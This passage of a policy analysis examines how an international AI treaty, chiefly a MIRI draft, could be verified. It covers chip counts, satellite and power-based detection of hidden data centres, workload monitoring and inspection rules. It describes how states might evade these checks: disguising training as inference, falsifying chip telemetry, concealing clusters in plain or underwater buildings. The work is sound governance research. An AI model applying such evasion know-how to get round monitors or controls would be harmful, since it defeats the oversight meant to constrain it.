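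The total 8-bit capacity of all AI chips sold has also grown since then, increasing 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026, according to newer Epoch AI figures reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). At that rate, 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would become 52 million by the end of 2026. If a twentieth of them still had no known owner, the number unaccounted for would rise from one million to 2.6 million. It may be smaller, because large companies own a growing share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

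Estimates for China are much less certain. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the capacity smuggled into China through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all Chinese capacity. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* compares two estimates of the total. One adds up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing and comes to 2.7 million. The other works backwards from what Chinese companies use AI for and comes to 2.8 million.

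The close match depends on the estimate from use, which assumes that 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. If the true figure were 10 per cent, the total would be 5.6 million, and if it were 30 per cent, 1.9 million. Counting can limit how large a hidden stock could be, but it can't show that there is none, because a secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be too small to detect within that range.

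### What satellites can see

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands around the building or on the roof. This equipment is one of the main signs Epoch AI looks for in satellite images, according to TechSpot. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate how much weaker this sign becomes as sites get smaller. The table also shows how quickly each site could reach the threshold for MIRI's ban on training, and when Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have found all sites above that size.

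| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | MIRI's target for finding them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plant | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
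| 16 | 16 kilowatts | Nothing distinctive | 2 years | Year 2 |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of tall cooling towers beside such a small building would therefore stand out. A site with 1,000 chips has no such towers, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

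The evidence that satellite images can reveal data centres as small as 10 megawatts comes from a detection program that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. In its test sample, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the 0.5-megawatt sites was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that could find half of all small data centres would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The sample also included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the program might start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

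The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so a program that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce almost six thousand false alarms. The MIRI draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections in a country each year, so analysts would need other evidence to shorten the list of flagged buildings.

The limit also depends on power, so it shifts as chips improve. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. By that rule, ten megawatts can run about 7,000 H100s, or enough newer GB200 chips to match about 10,000 H100s. A later generation would fit still more computing into a site that can't be recognised in satellite images. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on more efficient chips.

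Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites, from the side as well as from above, but these pictures too show only the outside of a building. Both also need permission to enter the country's airspace, which a government hiding a data centre could refuse.

### Sites that someone has hidden

All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although concealing 100,000 would be difficult. A site of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less compute than that. The uncertain range therefore includes sites that could train a leading model, and Koopmanschap and Barten say that researchers have studied concealment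 too little to narrow it.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that a state could power and cool 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but would struggle to repair them. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians often fix such faults by hand.

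An underwater data centre would be hard to detect once it was running, but its construction would not be, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables it needs. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to build underground or use what looks like an ordinary industrial building, where staff can reach the machines. Those sites may be easier to find once they are running, but building them attracts less attention.

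If hidden data centres are easiest to detect during construction, a search that starts when the agreement takes effect may be too late for sites already built. Governments can check archived satellite images, but only for places and dates that satellites photographed.

The MIRI draft forbids deliberate concealment from other states' satellites and sensors, using language from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Inspectors could therefore establish a violation by finding camouflage, even if they couldn't see what was underneath. The ban would be harder to apply to a data centre in a plain warehouse, since the owner could claim to have chosen the building because it was cheap.

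### Power records

Most businesses use much less electricity at night, but a data centre draws about the same amount day and night. Electricity companies can search their records for this pattern. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten puts the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, though it probably omits some Chinese sites. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similar demand, but inspectors could visit them all. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter for chips.

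The method stops working for smaller data centres. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than 100 kilowatts, but so do very many supermarkets, cold stores and telephone exchanges. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government could prevent. A site with its own generators never appears in the records, and having them is no longer suspicious in itself, because American AI companies have openly begun to build their own power plants.

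### Sales records

Sales records could help find undeclared data centres of any size, because sellers can record small orders as easily as large ones. The MIRI draft proposes collecting several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. Even a secret government project probably bought its chips through a company that kept accounts. Scher and Thiergart prefer this approach to searching for secret buildings, partly because distributed training lets many small sites do the work of a large one.

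Sales records can trace chips only as far as the last honest seller, and they identify a buyer but not where the chips are. Comparing two countries' trade records can still reveal shipments missing from one of them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI. The difference is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it doesn't show who has the servers now.

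Scher and colleagues rate sales records as more useful to foreign inspectors than to the home government for finding clusters of 16 to 100 chips. They don't explain this, and the opposite seems more likely. A national government can demand complete records from companies on its territory, while foreign inspectors would probably see only samples.

### Interviews

Building a data centre takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment suppliers and security guards. Some of them will know what an undeclared building is for. Police can question people in their own country, but inspectors working abroad need the host government's permission, and its officials may want to attend the interviews. The MIRI draft's appendix therefore treats interviews as a spot check on what national authorities report. Interviews also become less useful as sites get smaller, because a hundred chips in a container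 may need only one or two trusted technicians.

### Whistleblowers

A whistleblower may be the only source of information about a data centre inside a military base. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that insiders can report small clusters as well as large ones, so whistleblowing would still work if distributed training became more common. It doesn't require the host government's help, but an insider must be willing to take the risk.

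Article X of the MIRI draft goes further than nuclear inspection agreements, which have no explicit protection for informants. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers who report in good faith, and also their families and close associates. Its main provisions are:

- Parties must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and imprisonment.
- Confidentiality contracts can't stop someone from reporting a violation.
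- The treaty's technical body and national authorities must run secure channels, which may accept anonymous reports.
- Parties must offer asylum or similar protection, travel documents and safe transit.

Most of these protections depend on the government that the whistleblower accuses. A state that hides a data centre in breach of the agreement would probably also break its promise not to punish whoever revealed it. Asylum is more credible because another country provides it, but the whistleblower has to leave their own country first.

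The article also requires the technical body to protect whistleblowers' identities and disclose them only when "strictly necessary", which conflicts with the body's duty to pass everything it receives to the United States and China. If a Chinese engineer reported a secret Chinese site, the body would have to send the report to Beijing, and the details might identify the engineer even without a name. The agreement should exempt these reports from automatic sharing and keep them from the accused state until the source is safe.

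Scher and colleagues consider paying whistleblowers but leave it out of the text, because governments might see it as paying their citizens to defect. This objection would be weaker if the money came from the technical body instead of a rival state.

### The first 120 days

Satellites can find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the MIRI draft requires Parties to declare anything above 16, a threshold about 600 times lower. Inspectors would depend on records and people to find undeclared sites between those two sizes.

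The draft's legal deadline is also too short for its own plan. Parties have 120 days to move and register every covered cluster, but the appendix forecasts that authorities will take two years to find those with between 16 and 100 chips. If that forecast is right, most Parties would be in breach on day 121. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 117 days, just before its owner had to register it, and could do so six times in two years.

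Scher and colleagues have a reasonable answer to part of this problem, which is to leave small clusters mainly to national authorities. These authorities can make reporting compulsory, demand sales records and send in the police. Scher and colleagues would also offer owners money or cheap electricity to hand over their chips, and use undercover officers to catch people who trade in unregistered ones. Starting with the largest sites would bring most of the world's computing capacity under monitoring within days, because a few companies own so much of it. Protecting whistleblowers would help uncover whatever the authorities missed.

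This plan should work well for a university with three servers or a company that forgot about some old ones. It would be much less effective against a government that hides its own chips, because that government would also run the search. Scher and colleagues recognise this as a significant challenge. They think large secret state facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build them as they come to see AI as more important to their security.

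Nuclear inspectors have had some success in checking a state's first declaration. In 1992 they took samples at North Korean plants and found that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Chips leave no such residue to sample, and an empty room doesn't show how many servers it used to hold, so inspectors would have to compare a state's declaration with factory and sales records.

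The draft also gives states a reason to keep quiet about honest mistakes. A Party that discovers a forgotten cluster on day 130 has missed the deadline, and Article V has no grace period. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, Albania reported about 16 tonnes of chemical agent that it had found in old bunkers years after joining, and then destroyed it under international supervision. An AI agreement could encourage such reports by promising not to penalise states that promptly report late discoveries. It could also put the appendix's staged dates into the binding text. A ban on moving chips without permission should apply from the day of signature, so that nobody can use the waiting period to hide them.

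### Whether old chips stop mattering

If inspectors track every new chip from the factory, hidden chips should become a smaller problem as they age. Epoch AI estimates that an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. It also estimates that total capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, so the newest chips make up most of it. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) reports a forecast of about 200 million AI chips by the end of 2028, ten times the number in mid-2026. A million hidden chips would then fall from 5 per cent of the total to half a per cent.

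The share is misleading, though, because a million chips can train the same model whether the rest of the world has 20 million or 200 million. An agreement that limited production would also slow the growth that makes the share shrink. Chips don't all fail at once, either. Those in storage hardly wear out, and a secret project could keep a cluster running with parts from broken machines.

Better algorithms could easily outweigh the loss of old chips. Suppose that half of a hidden stock fails over four years, while training efficiency improves sixfold a year:

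effective capacity after four years = ½ × 6⁴ = 648 times the original

Even if methods improve threefold a year, the half of the chips that survive after four years could do about 40 times as much as the whole stock could at the start. Ageing reduces the danger only if the ban on research keeps better methods away from whoever holds the chips. If the ban kept all improvements from them, the hidden capacity would halve in those four years and might be nearly gone a few years later.

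Tracking new chips is still essential, because otherwise a secret project could keep replacing its old ones indefinitely. But a hidden site with 10,000 H100s needs four months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, long before the age of its chips becomes a problem. Scher and colleagues therefore want national authorities to start locating clusters of more than 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect.

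## Checking what declared data centres do

Once a Party declares a data centre, inspectors know where its chips are but not what they compute. The servers look much the same whether they are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. Inspectors could find out most reliably by reading the operator's code, data and model weights, but those are its most valuable secrets, and neither the United States nor China would show them to the other's inspectors. Researchers have therefore looked for checks that reveal whether a data centre is complying and almost nothing else.

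Yonadav Shavit set out much of the approach in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and developers would keep records of each training run. Inspectors could then test whether the recorded steps produced those weights. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues extend the idea to running models. Inspectors at a declared site would have to confirm that the operator did the work it declared, that the rules allowed this work, and that the chips did nothing else.

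### From a declaration to a verdict

Put together, the proposals give a procedure like this:

1. The operator keeps a full record of its work, including code, data and saved versions of the weights, but gives inspectors only a hash of each part, which reveals almost nothing and exposes any later change to the record.
2. Inspectors choose parts of the record at random, after they have received the hashes.
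3. The operator sends the chosen files to a separate data centre that both sides trust. Computers there check the files against the hashes, repeat the calculation and compare the results.
4. The same computers test whether the work was allowed, for example whether a training run stayed below the FLOP limit.
5. Inspectors receive a pass or a fail.
6. Inspectors add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the time. Sensors help them to judge whether the chips did anything else.

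The trusted data centre has to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat. In Baker and colleagues' design, the inspecting side supplies the computers and guards them against tampering. The inspected side controls the rooms around them, where it can search people as they leave, block radio signals and limit how much data gets out. Baker and colleagues list building such a data centre among the unsolved problems.

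Choosing chips for this data centre is difficult. The easiest way to repeat a calculation from Huawei chips is to use Huawei chips, but American inspectors would suspect them of containing hidden functions, as Chinese inspectors would suspect Nvidia chips. Baker and colleagues suggest that the operator could translate its code to run on chips the inspectors trust. Inspectors could also imitate the suspect chip in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much as using the real chip, so it would be practical only for tiny samples.

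When inspectors rerun a calculation to check a data centre's records, the results rarely match exactly, because chips may add up long lists of numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently. Inspectors therefore have to accept a near match, which leaves some room for forgery. Extra tests for forged records exist, but researchers do not yet have a complete set they trust.

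### How much work to re-run

If inspectors choose segments of the work at random, and a re-run always exposes a false one, the formula for random chip returns applies here too:

chance of catching a violation = 1 − (1 − share of work falsely declared)^(number of segments re-run)

| Share of work falsely declared | 30 segments | 300 segments | 3,000 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
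| 1% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

The size of the data centre matters even though it isn't in the formula, because a forbidden run of a given size would be a smaller share of the work at a larger site. Suppose a declared site has 100,000 H100s running at half speed with 8-bit numbers. In 90 days they would do about 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training run at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be 0.13 per cent of that, and inspectors would need to re-run about 2,300 segments for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

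The re-runs take little computing power. If each segment is an hour's work by one eight-chip server, they take 18,400 chip-hours, less than a ten-thousandth of the site's own work. A trusted data centre with 100 chips could do them in about eight days.

The real number of re-runs would be higher. If a re-run exposed a false segment only half the time, inspectors would need twice as many. If one accurately reported segment in a thousand failed to match, 2,300 re-runs would also produce two or three false alarms every quarter, which someone would have to investigate.

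An operator could pass every re-run of its declared work and still train a forbidden model on chips it had declared idle. To rule this out, inspectors need other evidence of what those chips are doing.

### Power readings

A busy chip must draw current, and a sensor on its cable can measure that current without relying on the operator's software. Training also produces a recognisable pattern, because power drops briefly each time the chip updates the weights and spends most of that step waiting for memory. Inference doesn't update the weights, so it lacks these drops.

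In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of computing unrelated to AI. Their program distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models it hadn't been trained on.

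The researchers then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. Without examples of the disguise to learn from, the program caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time, but the fourth only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the weight update raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

Chips can report their own power and temperature without extra sensors. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used such readings from nine types of GPU to detect training with 98 per cent accuracy, but caught only 43 per cent of training when it was disguised in the way that was hardest to detect. The larger problem is that these readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a determined state could falsify them.

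Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a monitor that compares a chip's activity with recordings of permitted work and flags anything different, so it needs no examples of cheating. In a day of test recordings, the monitor caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

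That false-alarm rate would be far too high for a large site. If every chip had its own sensor, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour at that rate. Inspectors could respond only when many sensors raised alarms together, which makes sense because large training runs use many chips, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have.

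The monitor also depends on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If inspectors forget to record one kind of work, the monitor raises constant alarms when it occurs, so they soon notice. It is worse if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, because the monitor may then miss hidden training later and give them no warning. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly run some training themselves to see whether the monitor reacts.

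One power meter for a whole building would be cheaper than a sensor on every chip. Thousands of chips training one model go through each step together, which makes the building's power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a program that looks for this pattern, but tested it on simulated power readings, not on a real data centre.

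*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines how much hidden computation a power reading can rule out. Inspectors can rule out much more if they can re-run the declared work, because they then know how much power it should have used.

Even a small share of unexplained computing matters when the limit is low. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the work of 100,000 H100s, the other 5 per cent would equal the work of 5,000 chips. Those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, but would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's plan. Baker and colleagues study only the use of thousands of chips for several months, and 2,000 H100s do about 10²⁵ FLOP in two months, ten times MIRI's limit. Their methods therefore suit the higher limits much better than MIRI's.

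### Network taps and slow cables

To use the results of a hidden training run elsewhere, its owner has to get them out of the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. The gateway hashes everything that enters or leaves and sends inspectors only the hashes. The operator stores the original data and must produce whatever part the inspectors ask for. With 3,200 random requests, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand.

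Neither side has to trust the other's processors. A glass splitter on the inspectors' line lets the operator see exactly what the inspectors receive. The gateway rewrites the timing and other incidental details of the traffic, because someone could otherwise use them to hide a message. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, but so far they have published only a design.

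The operator would have to store a lot of data. A service that sends 50 tokens a second to each of a million users, at about 200 bytes per token, produces about 78 petabytes in 90 days. A company that spends billions on chips can afford to store that much. The gateway would also not detect a hidden model that the operator used only inside the building, for example to do research.

Taps between the chips would reveal more, because they could record the calculation as it happened. But the fastest links between chips often use proprietary hardware, sometimes in the same package as the chip, so manufacturers would have to redesign that hardware to allow taps.

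A simpler method is to use slow cables, which allow inference but hinder training. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code.

Training methods that need less communication weaken this check. The size of the groups is also a problem, because even a completely isolated group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 91 days, though it would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷. Enforcing MIRI's limit would require much smaller groups, and many large models wouldn't fit on them.

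### Cameras, seals and the chips themselves

Cameras can show that nobody has moved the chips or interfered with the sensors, but not whether the chips are being used for training or inference. Nuclear inspectors already rely on cameras, and the IAEA has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities around the world. Avellar and Grunewald rate remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, though fairly invasive.

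In principle, the best evidence of what chips are doing could come from the chips themselves. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, and that software could sign a certificate for each piece of work, stating which code and data produced which result. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without either seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version of this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

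The inspected state owns the chips and can take its time attacking them. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of this type of security feature. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after the chips are made, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Each government would also have to trust the other's chipmakers.

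### What is ready

| Method | What it could show | State in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, cameras and seals | Chips and sensors stay in place | Ready | Reveals little about the work |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Groups can't easily train together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment | Newer training methods need less communication |
| Re-running samples | Declared work is genuine | Needs a trusted data centre and better tests for forgery | Misses work that nobody declared |
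| Power sensors | Chips are doing undeclared work | Tests on single chips | False alarms and margins of error |
| Network taps | Declared records match the data entering and leaving | Published design | Misses results that stay inside |
| On-chip certificates | What each chip ran | Early commercial features, probably insecure against states | Both sides must trust the manufacturer |

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They make deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that training across many small sites will work well and that algorithms may improve quickly. In the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate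 that on-chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. They think fitting these mechanisms to existing chips might take another one to two years.

The periods in these forecasts are measured from the start of a large programme. The 2026 tests are encouraging, but only a few researchers ran them, mostly on one chip at a time. Five years is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. If governments wanted an agreement next year, they would have to start with the methods that are ready now.

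Scher and Thiergart argue that access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors who live beside a data centre, watch its staff and see some of its code could learn a lot without new devices. American regulators already station two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. But greater access also gives inspectors more to steal, and they still can't be sure of catching a sophisticated cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an earlier assessment that the strictest level of AI audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests on hardware and monitoring for active deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

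### Why inference is harder to judge

Under the drafts, a training run is illegal mainly because of its size. Inspectors can check the size by counting operations, without understanding what the model learns. They may also have weeks to catch a large run, which leaves behind a new set of weights.

Whether inference is legal depends on what someone uses it for. The same model on the same chips can help a student with an essay or a laboratory with designing a better training method, and a power sensor would detect little difference. To judge the use, someone has to read the questions and answers, which may contain medical records, trade secrets or military plans.

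Random sampling doesn't help much here either. It works for training because a large forbidden run fills many segments. If only one request in a million is forbidden, a sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3 per cent chance of including it. Inspectors would need to screen every request, probably with another AI system that ran in a secure facility and reported only suspected violations. Both sides would have to trust that system, and it would have to recognise dangerous research that its designers hadn't foreseen.

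Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking for dangerous inference is much harder than checking for training. They point out that AI companies already screen requests for help with biological weapons, but say they don't know how complete this screening is. It also wouldn't catch a company whose own researchers were using its model to improve AI, because the company does the screening itself. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one closely watched data centre, so that inspectors at least know where all its inference runs. They also suggest training models to refuse to help break international agreements. They think developers could probably do this for the models of 2024 with a few years' work, but that it might be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

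### What switching chips off would solve

The MIRI draft requires an operator to power chips off if the draft's technical body decides that the available methods don't give enough assurance about how the chips are used. Inspectors must then keep confirming that the chips stay off.

This avoids most of the problems above. Inspectors don't need to distinguish training from inference, read anyone's data or trust a chip's own report. A simple power meter would show if a large part of the site had started up again. The operator reveals only that its machines are idle.

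Switching off data centres is also expensive. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3 billion, and users would lose access to the services running on them. Since current methods can't reliably rule out cheating by a state, a strict technical body might have to switch off much of the world's AI capacity on the first day. Scher and colleagues similarly expect that chips would have to be monitored continuously on site or stay off until verification technology matures. Governments could limit the cost by switching off only the sites best suited to large training runs.

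Idle chips could still be used in a breakout, but the draft's voting rules are a more basic problem. The United States and China each have a veto over the technical body, so either could block an order to power off its own data centres, or a monitoring method it found too revealing. The draft also mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely, but either state could protect its own chips from being disabled. The agreement should make powering off automatic, without a vote, when an operator refuses a required check.

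### Who can order an inspection

Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would already be present at declared data centres. To enter an undeclared site, they would need a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site suspected of a violation. Any Party could request one, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. China could therefore block an inspection even if the United States had photographs of a secret Chinese cluster, and the United States could block inspections of its own sites. Either could also block an inspection of a friendly country.

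Scher and colleagues say they modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but that treaty has nearly the opposite voting rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the members of a 41-state council, or 31 states, vote within twelve hours to stop it. They may stop it only if the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote, so all 31 votes must come from other governments.

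The argument for requiring consensus is that both powers might otherwise refuse to join, since each would worry that the other could use inspections to look inside military or intelligence sites. Vetoing an inspection would also make other states suspicious. But a government that has hidden a data centre has presumably accepted some suspicion already, and would much rather veto an inspection than have the data centre found.

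A three-quarters rule can't work in a council of two, but older treaties between two rivals offer another solution. The INF Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, and fewer after that. New START allowed the United States and Russia 18 a year each. Under both treaties, the inspected side had no vote on whether an inspection went ahead. Inspectors could visit only sites that both sides had listed in advance, so the inspections were less sweeping than a search of any suspicious building. An AI agreement could give each power a small number of inspections by right and keep the consensus rule for any others.

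Governments that have the right to inspect may not use it. No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. Requesting one means accusing another state, which damages relations and embarrasses the accuser if inspectors find nothing. Inspectors relied mostly on routine visits, and by 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. They were less successful with undeclared weapons. Syria, for example, used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. If an AI agreement made short-notice visits routine, with some sites chosen at random, governments wouldn't have to accuse anyone.

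### Twenty-four hours, twenty times a year

The MIRI draft gives the host state 24 hours to let inspectors in after the Executive Council calls for an inspection. On paper, this is faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a state keep inspectors outside the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision. China would learn of a request about its own site when the Council received it, and could spend weeks asking for more information before the 24 hours began. Officials "from a Party" may search people and vehicles leaving the site during those 24 hours, but the host is a Party, so its own police would qualify. The right to search should belong to the technical body and begin when someone makes the request.

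A day is long enough to stop a training run and delete the files, but not to empty a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s has 1,250 eight-chip servers, each weighing more than 100 kilograms. Inspectors who found the servers wouldn't need to know what they had been used for, because an undeclared cluster is itself a violation. The 24-hour rule is adequate for catching large undeclared clusters if the 24 hours start promptly, but a few servers could be removed in an hour.

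The draft also requires both the inspected state and the state requesting the inspection to approve the inspectors. The technical body would keep lists of approved people, which should prevent most delays. The Chemical Weapons Convention is clearer on this point, since a state can reject an inspector when it receives the list but not after an inspection is announced.

The Council could change the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. Some limit is reasonable, because a hostile government could otherwise use inspections to harass a rival's industry. Twenty should be enough to follow up good tips, but it is too few for a search. If analysts had a list of 200 suspicious buildings and one of them held a secret cluster, inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching it in the first year. The limit is also the same for Luxembourg as for the United States, which has thousands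 of data centres. A better limit would scale with a country's computing capacity and exclude inspections that uncover a violation.

### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

The MIRI draft allows different checks at different declared sites. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues have in mind intelligence agencies and armed forces, since these may own large computers that have nothing to do with AI.

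Automated monitoring is the least developed part of verification, and the draft would rely on it most at the sites where a government could most easily cheat. The draft doesn't define sensitivity or limit how many sites a state may describe as sensitive, so a state could put its largest AI cluster inside a secret facility to get lighter checks. Inspectors would have less to check if Parties had to keep AI chips out of such buildings wherever possible. Where that isn't possible, the chips should stay switched off unless they can be checked effectively. Scher and colleagues recognise that unequal treatment could make the agreement look unfair to other members.

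### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 shows what can happen when a treaty provides for no inspections. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members hold vetoes. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

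Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections wouldn't catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets. The same objections apply to AI data centres. A fermenter can make vaccines or weapons, and staff can clean it in a few hours, much as an operator can wipe a server. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because inspectors can count them, whereas anyone with the right skills can grow bacteria from a tiny sample.

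### Reliance on each power's own intelligence

Because inspections can be vetoed, the MIRI draft depends heavily on what the United States and China can find out for themselves. It says that each will run its own verification effort, using its intelligence agencies and information from the technical body. Scher and colleagues decided against giving the technical body a full intelligence service, which they say would be unprecedented. They also think it unnecessary, since governments that fear superintelligence will spy on one another anyway.

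Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. They also suggest that smaller states could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, because each would have a strong interest in doing so. Spies and intercepted messages can also reveal what is happening inside a data centre, whereas satellite images show only the roof.

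A government that knows about a violation may be unable to prove it without revealing a source. Under this draft, it would also have to present its evidence to a council on which the accused may sit. Other states may not believe the accusation. In 2003 the United States wrongly told the Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Secret American or Chinese evidence would do little to persuade countries friendly to the other side. The technical body could employ its own analysts to study commercial satellite images, trade records and power data, as the IAEA does with satellite images of nuclear sites. Members would then have at least one assessment that neither power had written.

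## War, emergency, military use and withdrawal

Inspectors can check a data centre only while the host government lets them in and leaves the chips where they are. A war, a claimed emergency or a withdrawal from the agreement could end that cooperation within days. Drafters therefore have to decide which duties continue in wartime, what armed forces may do in peacetime, and what a state must give up when it withdraws.

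MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, has no article on armed conflict. Neither does the earlier version that accompanied a 2025 book, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. A state at war could still rely on several of the draft's clauses:

- Parties may move chips in an emergency and report the move afterwards.
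- The technical body may monitor a site differently if it is sensitive for national security.
- Parties may use force, as a last resort, against anyone who is developing superintelligence. The draft calls this a Protective Action.
- A Party may withdraw on 12 months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk.

The treaties that Miotti (2023) and Scholefield and colleagues propose both cover military AI. This prevents a peacetime exemption for armed forces, but it doesn't settle whether a state under attack could suspend either treaty. The Pause Button, *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal are policy plans, so negotiators would have to write the wartime rules.

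### What general law would decide

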